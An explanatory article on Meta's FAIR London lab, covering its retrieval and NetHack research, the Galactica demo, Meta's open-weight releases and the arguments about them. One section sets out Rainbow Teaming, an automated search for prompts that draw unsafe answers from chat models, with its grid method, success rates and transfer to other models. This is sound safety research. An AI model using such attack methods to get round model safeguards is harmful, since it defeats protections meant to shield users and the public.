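# Meta's FAIR London lab, open models and the AI safety debate

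## What FAIR London is and what it published

FAIR London is the London site of Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), a research lab at Meta. Facebook founded the lab in 2013 as Facebook AI Research and renamed it after the company became Meta in 2021. Other FAIR sites have included Menlo Park in California, New York, Paris, Montreal and Tel Aviv. Since 2025 FAIR has been part of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that makes Meta's current AI models.

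The lab comes up in arguments about AI safety largely because of what others at Meta did and said. Meta began letting outsiders download its Llama language models in 2023, and Yann LeCun, FAIR's first director and later Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The London researchers mostly produced papers and code, much of which has no direct bearing on whether models should be released openly or whether AI threatens humanity.

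### A lab with one foot in the universities

The site took shape in 2018. That July, Facebook announced that Andrea Vedaldi, who co-led a computer vision group at Oxford, would join the London office while keeping the Oxford post, to work on how machines can learn to understand images and 3D shapes. The team from Bloomsbury AI, a British start-up that built software for understanding text, arrived at the same time. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook acquires UK AI and natural language startup* put the price of the start-up at $23 million to $30 million and reported that analysts thought Facebook mainly wanted the staff, in particular Sebastian Riedel, its head of research and a professor at University College London (UCL).

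Double appointments like these were common across FAIR, and they gave researchers a strong reason to publish, which they did. Facebook compared these researchers to professors of medicine or law who also practise, and promised that they would be free to set their own agenda. Facebook's *FAIR unveils U.K. PhD program in partnership with UCL* (2021) formalised the London lab's link with the university, announcing places for four doctoral students in the first year, each with a mentor at the London site. It named Riedel, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette as FAIR London researchers who also held UCL posts, and listed the site's strengths as 3D computer vision, language processing that draws on stored knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

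### Papers, weights and open source

"Open" can mean at least three things here, and much of the later argument about Meta depends on which meaning a speaker intends.

Anyone can read a published research paper, but it may not come with a model they can run. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper but did not release the model. When a model has open weights, people can download the numbers it learned in training and run it on their own machines. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 this way, but the licence forbids some uses and the company has not disclosed where the training data came from. For these reasons, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disputes Meta's description of Llama as open source.

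Under the Initiative's 2024 definition, open-source AI is a system that people may freely use, study, modify and share. The developer must release the code for processing the data and for training and running the model, and must describe the data well enough for others to re-create it. The weights must also be open, but the developer does not have to publish a research paper. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in 2025 with its weights, data and code, is one of the few large language models that meet this definition.

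### Which papers are London's?

Meta's papers usually name the company but not the city, so it is hard to credit work to a single FAIR site. The strict approach is to count a work as London's only if a source places its lead author or senior researchers there. This will miss some work done in London, but the alternative is to guess from surnames and later careers, which seems worse.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is probably the site's most influential idea, and it is easy to attribute to London. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) lists only institutions in its byline: Facebook AI Research, UCL and New York University. But Facebook's announcement of the PhD programme places the lead author, Patrick Lewis, and two co-authors, Riedel and Rocktäschel, at the London site. Merritt (2023), who spoke to Lewis for *What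 Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*, also describes the work as coming from a new London AI lab.

The problem was that a language model keeps what it knows in its weights, where nobody can easily inspect or correct it, and that it sometimes makes things up. RAG gives the model a library to consult. It works like this:

1. The team cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
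2. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a vector too, and the system picks out the handful of passages whose vectors match it best.
3. A language model reads the question together with each of those passages and works out how likely each possible answer is.
4. The system weights these likelihoods by how well each passage matched, and adds them up.

In symbols, if *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *z* a passage, then

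$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. Suppose there are two, with match scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives some answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A variant of the method repeats this sum for every word, so that one answer can draw on several passages.

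Nobody had to tell the system during this training which passage was the right one. It saw questions with their answers, and adjusted the question network and the language model until the right answers became more probable. (The retriever did have a head start. It came from an earlier system that had learned from questions paired with suitable passages.)

Lewis and colleagues tested the method on several sets of factual questions. On one of them, Natural Questions, RAG gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time. A much larger Google model that relied on memory alone scored 34.5%, and the best earlier system with retrieval scored 41.5%. That earlier retrieval system stayed slightly ahead of RAG on the standard test set of another collection, TriviaQA. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues written by RAG and by the same language model without the library. They found RAG's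 clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other model's in 7.1%. The team also showed that it could update the system's information by swapping in a new library, without retraining.

The code was released with the paper. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a post for developers, Riedel, Kiela and colleagues promised that developers could use the method with just five lines of code. By the time Merritt interviewed Lewis, the name covered a family of methods in hundreds of papers and dozens of commercial services. FAIR London can claim to have led the project, but not to have done all of it. Lewis credited major contributions to Ethan Perez, then at New York University, and Douwe Kiela of FAIR, and the retriever that made the first results so good came from another Meta team.

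*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020), from the same year, also counts as FAIR London work, though the evidence is slightly weaker. The paper turned NetHack, a 1987 computer game, into a test bed for reinforcement learning. In the game, the player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch an amulet and then get back out. The paper's last two authors, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, are both documented at FAIR London. The guest notes to Weights & Biases' *Tim & Heinrich* list the lead author, Heinrich Küttler, at FAIR but don't name a city. Another author, Alexander Miller, spent two years in London helping Meta's AI research grow in Europe, according to an MLconf speaker biography, which doesn't give the dates.

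NetHack is an old game, but it generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent has to learn something general. Programs had been getting good scores on simpler games partly by memorising them. One leading method, Go-Explore, worked by returning to places it had already reached, which is only possible if the game is the same each time. NetHack also runs fast because it draws its world in text characters, and speed matters when training takes a billion steps. Its rules are very detailed. For instance, a player can grease a bag to keep scrolls dry when crossing water, but a cursed can of grease makes the hero's hands slippery instead, and the hero drops the weapon.

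Küttler and colleagues trained agents on seven smaller tasks, such as finding the stairs or collecting gold, and in one set-up the agents reached the stairs about 77% of the time. They defined solving the whole game as winning ten times in a row, with random characters in dungeons the agent had never seen, and wrote in 2020 that they thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future. They released the environment as open-source software, and other researchers have used it, including in *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games.

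### Galactica, a harder case

Galactica was a language model for science, and the most public failure of Meta's AI research before Llama. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues trained it on scientific papers, reference works and databases, with special notation for chemical formulas and protein sequences. Their paper, *Galactica* (2022), reports that the largest version, with 120 billion parameters (weights), scored 20.4% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which was more than four times the size.

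Meta put a demo of Galactica online in mid-November 2022 and took it down after three days. Users had quickly got it to write false and sometimes offensive text in the style of a scientific article. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat in *What Meta learned from Galactica* that it had only ever been a research project. She said the gap between expectations and the state of the research was too big, and that Meta should have released it with a guide to responsible use. ChatGPT, which had the same tendency to invent things, appeared two weeks later and became a huge success.

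In remarks that Willison reproduced, the lead author, Ross Taylor, said that the team of eight was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks". A base model has not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. Taylor told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the demo did block certain words, and that this also drew complaints because it blocked harmless uses too. The team had wanted to be first, and hoped to learn from what people typed. Lambert pointed out in the same interview that the models were still available, so people could go on running Galactica after Meta withdrew the demo website.

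Much of Galactica was quite likely made in London, but under the strict rule it does not count as FAIR London's work, because no source found here places the team at the FAIR London site when it built the model. Galactica came from the team behind Papers with Code, a free website that matched machine learning papers to their code. Taylor and Robert Stojnic started the site in 2018, and the company behind it was a London start-up. Facebook bought the company in December 2019, according to BetaKit's *A|I*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Taylor told Lambert that the team worked within a research organisation, and Coursera's *Papers With Code* describes the website as run under Meta AI Research, but the Galactica paper's byline gives only "Meta AI".

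### From FAIR to Llama

After Galactica, Meta's work on language models moved towards products. A separate generative AI (GenAI) organisation built the later Llama models, and many researchers moved there from FAIR. Meta profiles two of them, Emily D. and Mike L., on a recruitment page about Llama 3.1. Emily D., who spoke from New York, recalled that a main goal at FAIR had been to publish papers for academics. In the new group, research and product teams sat side by side. The page doesn't say that either researcher was based in London.

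Members of the Galactica team also went on to work on Llama. Taylor led work on reasoning for Llama 3, and a co-author, Thomas Scialom, discussed developing Llama 2 in SuperDataScience's *SDS 713* (2023). The reaction to Galactica also affected how Meta released the first Llama. According to VentureBeat, when LeCun was asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get it, he replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

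Roberta Raileanu is the only person in this account with both a documented London post and a documented part in Llama. Raileanu co-wrote the NetHack paper while at New York University and later worked for Meta's GenAI organisation in London. By Raileanu's own account, the job included starting and leading the team that taught Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine and a Python interpreter. This London contribution to Llama came from the product side, not from FAIR. A model that calls a search engine resembles RAG, which also looks things up before it answers, but Raileanu does not describe one as growing out of the other, and the idea was widely known by then. Rainbow Teaming, an automated way of finding prompts that make a model misbehave, is a separate link between research and Llama.

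### What became of the site

Some of the people who did this work left before Meta reorganised the lab. Lewis split a doctorate between FAIR and UCL, then stayed on as a research scientist before moving to the AI company Cohere (Machine Learning Street Talk, *#100 Dr. PATRICK LEWIS (co:here)*). Taylor left to found another start-up in London.

The larger changes came in 2025. In June Meta created MSL under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, and put FAIR inside it. In July it closed Papers with Code. In August it split MSL into four groups, including FAIR and a new team called TBD Lab, which took charge of the large language models. In October it cut about 600 jobs across MSL, and LeCun left the following month. In spring 2026 Meta cut some 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to different roles. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside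 Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) also reports a major reorganisation of the AI research division.

None of the sources for these cuts gives London's share or the number of researchers who remain at the site. FAIR still existed in late 2026 as one of MSL's four groups, and Meta was still adding new papers to its research website in October, which is some evidence that the lab is still publishing. These papers aren't evidence about London, because they carry the company's name and not the site's.

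## Red-teaming and other safety-relevant research from London

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully, so that the developer can fix the faults. Doing this by hand takes a lot of effort, and earlier automated methods tended to find many versions of the same fault. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) described an automated search designed to find many different faults.

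Rainbow Teaming lists Meta, UCL and Oxford as affiliations but gives no site for Meta. Samvelyan (2025), the lead author, describes a PhD "at FAIR and UCL" in the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* and thanks colleagues at "the FAIR and GenAI London office". That is enough to count the paper as FAIR London work under the strict attribution rule. The thesis also shows that researchers and product staff shared an office, so for some other papers it is easier to establish that the work came from London than that it came from FAIR.

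### A grid of faults

The team drew up a grid with ten types of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, along one side and ten styles of prompt along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

The program fills the grid by taking a prompt from one cell and having a language model rewrite it to suit another. The model under test answers the new prompt. A language model acting as judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. The program repeats this 2,000 times, working more often on the cells where it has had less success. It needs access to the model's answers but not its weights.

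The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because language models' comparisons match human judgments more often than their scores do, and because any scoring scale has a maximum, beyond which the search could not separate bad answers from worse ones.

The attack success rate is the share of prompts in the grid that draw an unsafe answer. Here is an invented example with 12 cells:

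| | Style A | Style B | Style C | Style D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Violence | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Self-harm | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |

Seven of the 12 prompts work, so the rate is 58%. In the grid, style D works for every type of risk and style C for none, which suggests that the model reacts more to how someone asks than to the topic. If another tester writes 12 variations of the fraud prompt in style D and seven of them work, the rate is again 58%, but this tester has examined only one cell. Training the model to refuse those prompts might not fix the other six weaknesses.

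One very effective prompt can spread to every cell of the grid with small changes, so the team threw out rewrites that were too close to the original. Without this filter, the success rate against one Llama model rose from 92% to 99%, but the test became less informative because the prompts were much more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording.

### What the search found

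Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search against four small chat models. It succeeded about 92% of the time against Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% of the time against Mistral 7B, made by a French company, and Vicuna 7B, which other researchers built on Llama 2. Larger versions of Llama 2 were no better at resisting the search, which succeeded against them at least 90% of the time.

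The 92% figure means that after 2,000 rounds of searching, the program had a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 cells. It is not the chance that an ordinary user of Llama 2 would get an unsafe answer.

The team also tried the prompts found for one model on the others. On average they worked about half as often as on the original target, but the rate varied widely. Prompts found for Mistral worked on Llama 2 1% of the time, while prompts found for Vicuna worked on Mistral 93% of the time. Prompts that had beaten the safer models generally transferred better. Those found for Llama 3 worked 66% of the time on GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model that the search had never targeted.

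The second half of the paper is about fixing the weaknesses the search found. The team ran the search 15 times on Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to 1,200 of them, and the team trained the 7B model on these pairs. They used the other 300 prompts, from three separate runs, to test it.

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
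| Attack success on the 300 test prompts, scored by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same, scored by Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Automated safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Automated helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| Attack success when the search starts again | 92% | 39% |

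The last row is the most important. The fall from 92% to 0.3% was measured on prompts from the same search on the same model as the training prompts. When the team ran the whole search again on the retrained model, they found working prompts for 39% of the cells. That is still a large improvement, and it is a better guide to what a persistent attacker would find, although it only tests the model against the same kind of search. PAIR is a more independent check, but it had succeeded only 14% of the time before retraining, so there was less room for improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and retraining to help more.

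Another worry is that language models do the scoring. On a sample of 100 prompts and answers, two people agreed with each other 83% of the time, while people agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. By that standard, the automated scorers are nearly as good as a second person.

The automated scores look much less reliable elsewhere in the paper. The team wrote 1,000 prompts for a separate benchmark of 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, while the benchmark's own classifier counted eight. Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR by both measures. In a cybersecurity version of the test, the automated scorer put the success rate at 100% for all four models, while human experts put it between 80% and 94%. Comparisons made with one scorer, such as before and after retraining, therefore seem more trustworthy than any single percentage.

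The evidence that retraining fixes faults is also narrower than the evidence that the search finds them. The search worked on models from several developers, but the team retrained only one small Meta model. The search also covers only categories the team chose in advance, so it cannot reveal other kinds of harm.

### What Meta used in Llama 3

Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), confirms that Rainbow Teaming played a small part in a Meta product. Most of Llama 3's safety training data came from people, through outside vendors. Meta added machine-generated examples from several techniques, including Rainbow Teaming. The paper reports no separate result for these examples, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

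Samvelyan's thesis makes the slightly larger claim that the method helped to evaluate Llama 3 as well as improve it. The Llama 3 paper supports the claim about improvement better than the one about evaluation, because the safety benchmarks it describes are built on prompts that people wrote.

Meta counted false refusals (harmless requests that the model turns down) as well as unsafe answers. The attack success rate doesn't measure false refusals, so a model that refused every request would have a perfect safety score but be useless. Meta trained Llama 3 on a mixture of safety data and ordinary helpful answers, including borderline requests that sound dangerous but are not. Samvelyan and colleagues had trained their model only on refusals, which they thought explained its small loss of helpfulness. They thought mixing in ordinary data would probably prevent this.

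The GenAI organisation, which built Llama 3, had its own red team, which is easy to confuse with the London research because it also recruited in London and Paris. The team included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning systems and harmful content, and people who knew particular languages and markets. They tested the model repeatedly during development, and Meta used their findings to improve its benchmarks and training data. They could also look for problems that Rainbow Teaming's single messages would miss. For example, they found that conversations with several turns mostly led to more harmful output.

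A third piece of red-teaming with a London connection came from outside Meta. In October 2023 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, had participants test whether Llama 2 would produce scientific disinformation.

### What human feedback does to a model

Rainbow Teaming uses a grid and a filter to make a language model's output more varied. An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), suggests one reason why models may need this. It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a helpful and cautious assistant.

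Robert Kirk was at UCL and did part of the work as an intern at Meta. The senior Meta author was Roberta Raileanu, whose London post is documented, and Samvelyan's thesis lists two more of the Meta authors among colleagues at the London office. The study is clearly London work, though FAIR's share of it is less certain.

RLHF has three stages. First, the model learns to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Then a second model, the reward model, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. Finally, the first model practises producing answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop it drifting too far from where it started, the training subtracts a penalty:

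$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the D term measures how far the model's choice of answers has moved from the SFT model's, and *β*, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.05, controls the size of the penalty.

They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama and compared models after SFT with models after all three stages. One pair learned to summarise Reddit posts and was then tested on summarising news articles. Another pair, which outside researchers had trained to follow instructions, was tested on new kinds of instructions, including ones with several steps. GPT-4 judged the answers.

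The RLHF models gave better answers than the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. This alone doesn't show that RLHF generalises better, because a model can do better on every task and still lose just as much when the task changes. On the news articles, both kinds of model lost about the same amount. RLHF had a clear advantage only on the hardest change, the instructions with several steps. This matters for safety training because users constantly ask for things that developers didn't anticipate, but the result is fairly narrow.

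The drawback of RLHF was less varied output. The team had each model summarise each of 500 posts 16 times. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, although a test of whether they contradicted one another showed no real difference. Its summaries of *different* posts also became somewhat more alike, as if the model had settled into one style. Raising the penalty made the answers worse and reduced variety further, although it might have been expected to help. The finding about variety comes from the summaries alone. The team saw no meaningful differences in the instruction task and suspected that their measures did not suit long answers.

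Kirk and colleagues suggested that SFT alone might be better for tasks that need varied output, such as red-teaming. They weren't sure whether the trade-off was fundamental or a fault of current methods. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) cites their study and, as its title suggests, tries to improve both in training. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved under simplifying assumptions that an upper limit on the generalisation error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so four times the data halves it. Such bounds usually concern new examples similar to the training data, which is an easier problem than moving from Reddit posts to news.

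### AI that does AI research

Two papers from 2025 concern a different risk, that AI systems might speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Alexandr Wang, who runs MSL, has since warned about self-improving AI.

Their London links are weaker. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and the University of Edinburgh as its institutions. Raileanu is a co-author, and Samvelyan's thesis names three other co-authors among the London colleagues it thanks, but this doesn't place the lead authors in London. There is no firm evidence of where Edan Toledo and colleagues worked on the other paper. Both papers are best described as Meta research, the first with some London participation.

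Zhao and colleagues built their test on a public competition to train a small language model, a copy of GPT-2, as fast as possible on one machine with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025 the competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an AI agent receives the program that set one record and has to match the next record. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers. If people cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cuts it to 9.5, the agent has recovered 0.5 of the 2 minutes and scores 25%.

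The team tested agents built on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. Given pseudocode, a plain-language description and a short paper explaining the human improvement, the best agent, using o3-mini, recovered 46%. It did worse when it had to build on its own earlier work, recovering about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

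Those last figures are the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, which requires gains to accumulate. Reproducing a known result is also easier than discovering one, and some of the human solutions may have been in the models' training data. But all four models are now well out of date, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

Toledo and colleagues used MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past machine learning competitions and can win medals. Such agents write many versions of a program and search for the best. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the team found that more advanced search methods brought little benefit when agents used a standard set of operators, the kinds of change an agent can make to its program. The operators were an important bottleneck. Agents could also be misled by scores on their practice data that did not carry over to the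 final test.

Zhao and colleagues also found that making many independent attempts often worked as well as refining earlier ones. *FML-bench* (2026) reports more mixed results across 18 research tasks. A simple agent that always built on its best result so far nearly matched the best of the more elaborate agents. But broader searches tended to do better when improvements were hard to find, and an agent that switched between the two approaches did best.

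Scores on MLE-bench have risen since. *MARS* (2026) lists official results in which an agent called ML-Master won medals in 24.4% of attempts and its successor in 42.2%. The successor ran on a newer language model, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from better agent design.

### Who does safety work at Meta now

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the founders would stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols. The Korean article *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026) named them as Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Song is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. Meta said at the time that it needed reliable systems because it was supplying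 AI products to billions of people and developing more advanced agents.

The arrangement lasted little more than three months. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* on 2 October that Meta was letting the group go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that it "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. His explanation leaves open whether the two sides disagreed about safety.

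Stone added that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and frontier risk (the dangers of the most advanced models). By Meta's account, the division that builds its current models is also responsible for work on their safety. FAIR is part of MSL and may well contribute, but Stone did not identify the teams involved or mention a role for London in the statement.

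## Meta's arguments for open weights and the objections to them

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has made the company's case for open weights in two long texts. He published the first, a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, in July 2024 alongside the largest Llama 3 model. The second is *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay he signed in August 2026, four months after the company launched a closed model.

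Together, the two texts rest on four claims: outside scrutiny makes open models safer, defenders with more resources can hold off people who misuse the models, openness stops a few companies or governments from gaining too much power, and a released model adds little to the harm people could already do.

### What Meta has released

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a file-sharing network.

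That June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment and should have expected the model to spread. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while Llama wrote it. This is weak evidence of danger, since a scammer can write such a message without help. The leak is better evidence, because it showed that limits on who may download a model last only until one recipient breaks them.

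Meta responded by opening up further.

| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama 1 | Gave them to approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published them, and allowed most commercial use |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Published them |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published two models, and announced a larger one without releasing it |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
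| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published them |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Had not said |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Published them, under the name Muse Spark Open |

The first sign of a retreat came in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in a letter about "personal superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human ability and works for individuals) that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a hint that Meta might scale back its open releases, and the first Muse Spark was closed. But safety may not have been the reason. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new AI division was up and running, which sounds more like a delay during a reorganisation.

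Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, on the same day as the essay. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta gave it a "permissive" open-source licence and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. When Muse Spark 1.3 appeared in September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3.

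Meta kept the promise in October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model built for coding and long autonomous tasks, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2, which Meta's name for it leaves out.

Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced what the company called its most capable models, which developers could use through Meta's API, a service that runs the model on the company's servers. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Muse Spark Open is the latest open release on record before December 2026. In 2026, Meta has therefore opened its smaller or older models and kept the strongest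 on its own servers. Either caution or a wish to protect its product could explain this practice.

### Scrutiny, and copies that nobody can recall

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the open-source operating system. He argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine and test them. The 2026 essay adds that users of open-source software can easily upgrade to the latest and most secure version.

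Outsiders who have the weights can certainly do more. They can study a model's inner workings, retrain it and check the developer's claims without asking permission. But some testing doesn't require weights. The Rainbow Teaming researchers, for example, needed them only to *fix* the faults they had found. (They worked with Meta, so this was not outside scrutiny in any case.)

The Linux comparison fails once someone finds a fault. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, or switch it off. Meta can publish a better version of an open model but can't change the copies people already have, as was the case with Galactica. Careful users will upgrade, but someone who finds the fault useful will keep the old version. People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

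Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that faults in an AI model are harder to repair than software bugs, which programmers can usually patch. The harm may also fall on people who never ran the model and so can't protect themselves by upgrading. They concluded that developers should not open-source some highly capable future models, at least at first. Developers could seek many of the benefits of open-sourcing in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deep access or releasing a model in stages.

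The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar view of the risks. Developers can't recall open weights, and misuse is harder to prevent or trace when people run a model where nobody monitors it. The report also recognises large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources.

In a March 2024 filing to the US government, Meta (2024) acknowledged that openness involves a trade-off between risk and reward, called itself "not dogmatic", and pointed to the safety tools it publishes, such as Llama Guard. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public. These measures help people who want to run a safe system but do much less to limit the risk from people who don't, and the argument from scrutiny does not resolve that problem.

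### Defenders with more computing power

In 2024 Zuckerberg addressed deliberate misuse by individuals and small groups separately from misuse by hostile states. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small groups in check. He doubted that keeping models closed would stop hostile states from getting them, because states are good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a portable drive.

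The 2026 essay repeats the first argument, except that defenders now have a head start instead of equal access. It says they will have more computing power and that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well".

Having more resources than attackers is enough only if defence takes about as many resources as attack, and it often takes more. Attackers can choose when and where to strike, so defenders have to protect everything all the time. Many of those defenders are hospitals, schools and small firms with no access to a government's computing power. The imbalance may be worse in biology, because someone releasing a dangerous pathogen has to succeed only once, while a vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute.

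Zuckerberg responds to concerns about biology by arguing that governments should control physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approve new treatments faster. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful cases begin to appear.

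The last point is the weakest, because waiting for evidence is reasonable when a decision can be undone, but Meta could change only its future releases. The rest of the argument depends on facts that nobody has yet established. The International AI Safety Report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberattacks, and the answer may differ for biology.

### Spreading power on Meta's terms

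The 2026 essay is mainly about concentration of power. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same holds for AI in general. People's values conflict, so no single system could be good for everyone, and safety has to come from many people and companies whose AI systems check one another.

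This is an argument for wide access, which Meta could also give billions of people through an app. Open weights add independence, because someone with their own copy doesn't have to worry that Meta will raise the price, change the model or cut them off. But building the next model would still take computing power that few companies have. Even running Muse Spark Open is expensive. Meta's example of a home set-up is two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

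Meta also has commercial reasons for openness, which Zuckerberg discussed in 2024. He did not want the company to depend on a rival's platform the way it had depended on Apple's, and he hoped that developers would build their tools around Llama. Meta could afford to give the model away because selling access to AI models was not its business.

A selfish motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but it suggests that Meta's openness may last only while it suits the company. Meta's decision about its strongest models, which it now offers to developers through an API, is therefore a better test of that openness than Llama was. Some people who favour open AI are wary for the same reason. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source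 AI is important but said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if they were fully open.

Meta keeps some of the power it says it is giving away, because its licences restrict who may use its models and for what. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it banned certain uses. The Open Source Initiative objected that a licence is not open source if it discriminates between users or purposes. Meta later excluded people and companies based in the European Union from its licence for the Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text.

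Meta's language has become more careful. The company accurately calls Muse Spark Open an "open-weight" model and says its licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use the model for free. The wording also has legal consequences in Europe. As Constantin explained, the EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source general-purpose models from some of the duties it places on developers, unless regulators class the model as a systemic risk.

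### How much harm a release adds

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that the starting point for judging a model should be whether it helps people do more harm than they could with information from a quick web search. This added risk is called marginal risk. If a model explains how to pick a lock, and thousands of websites already do, its explanation adds very little risk.

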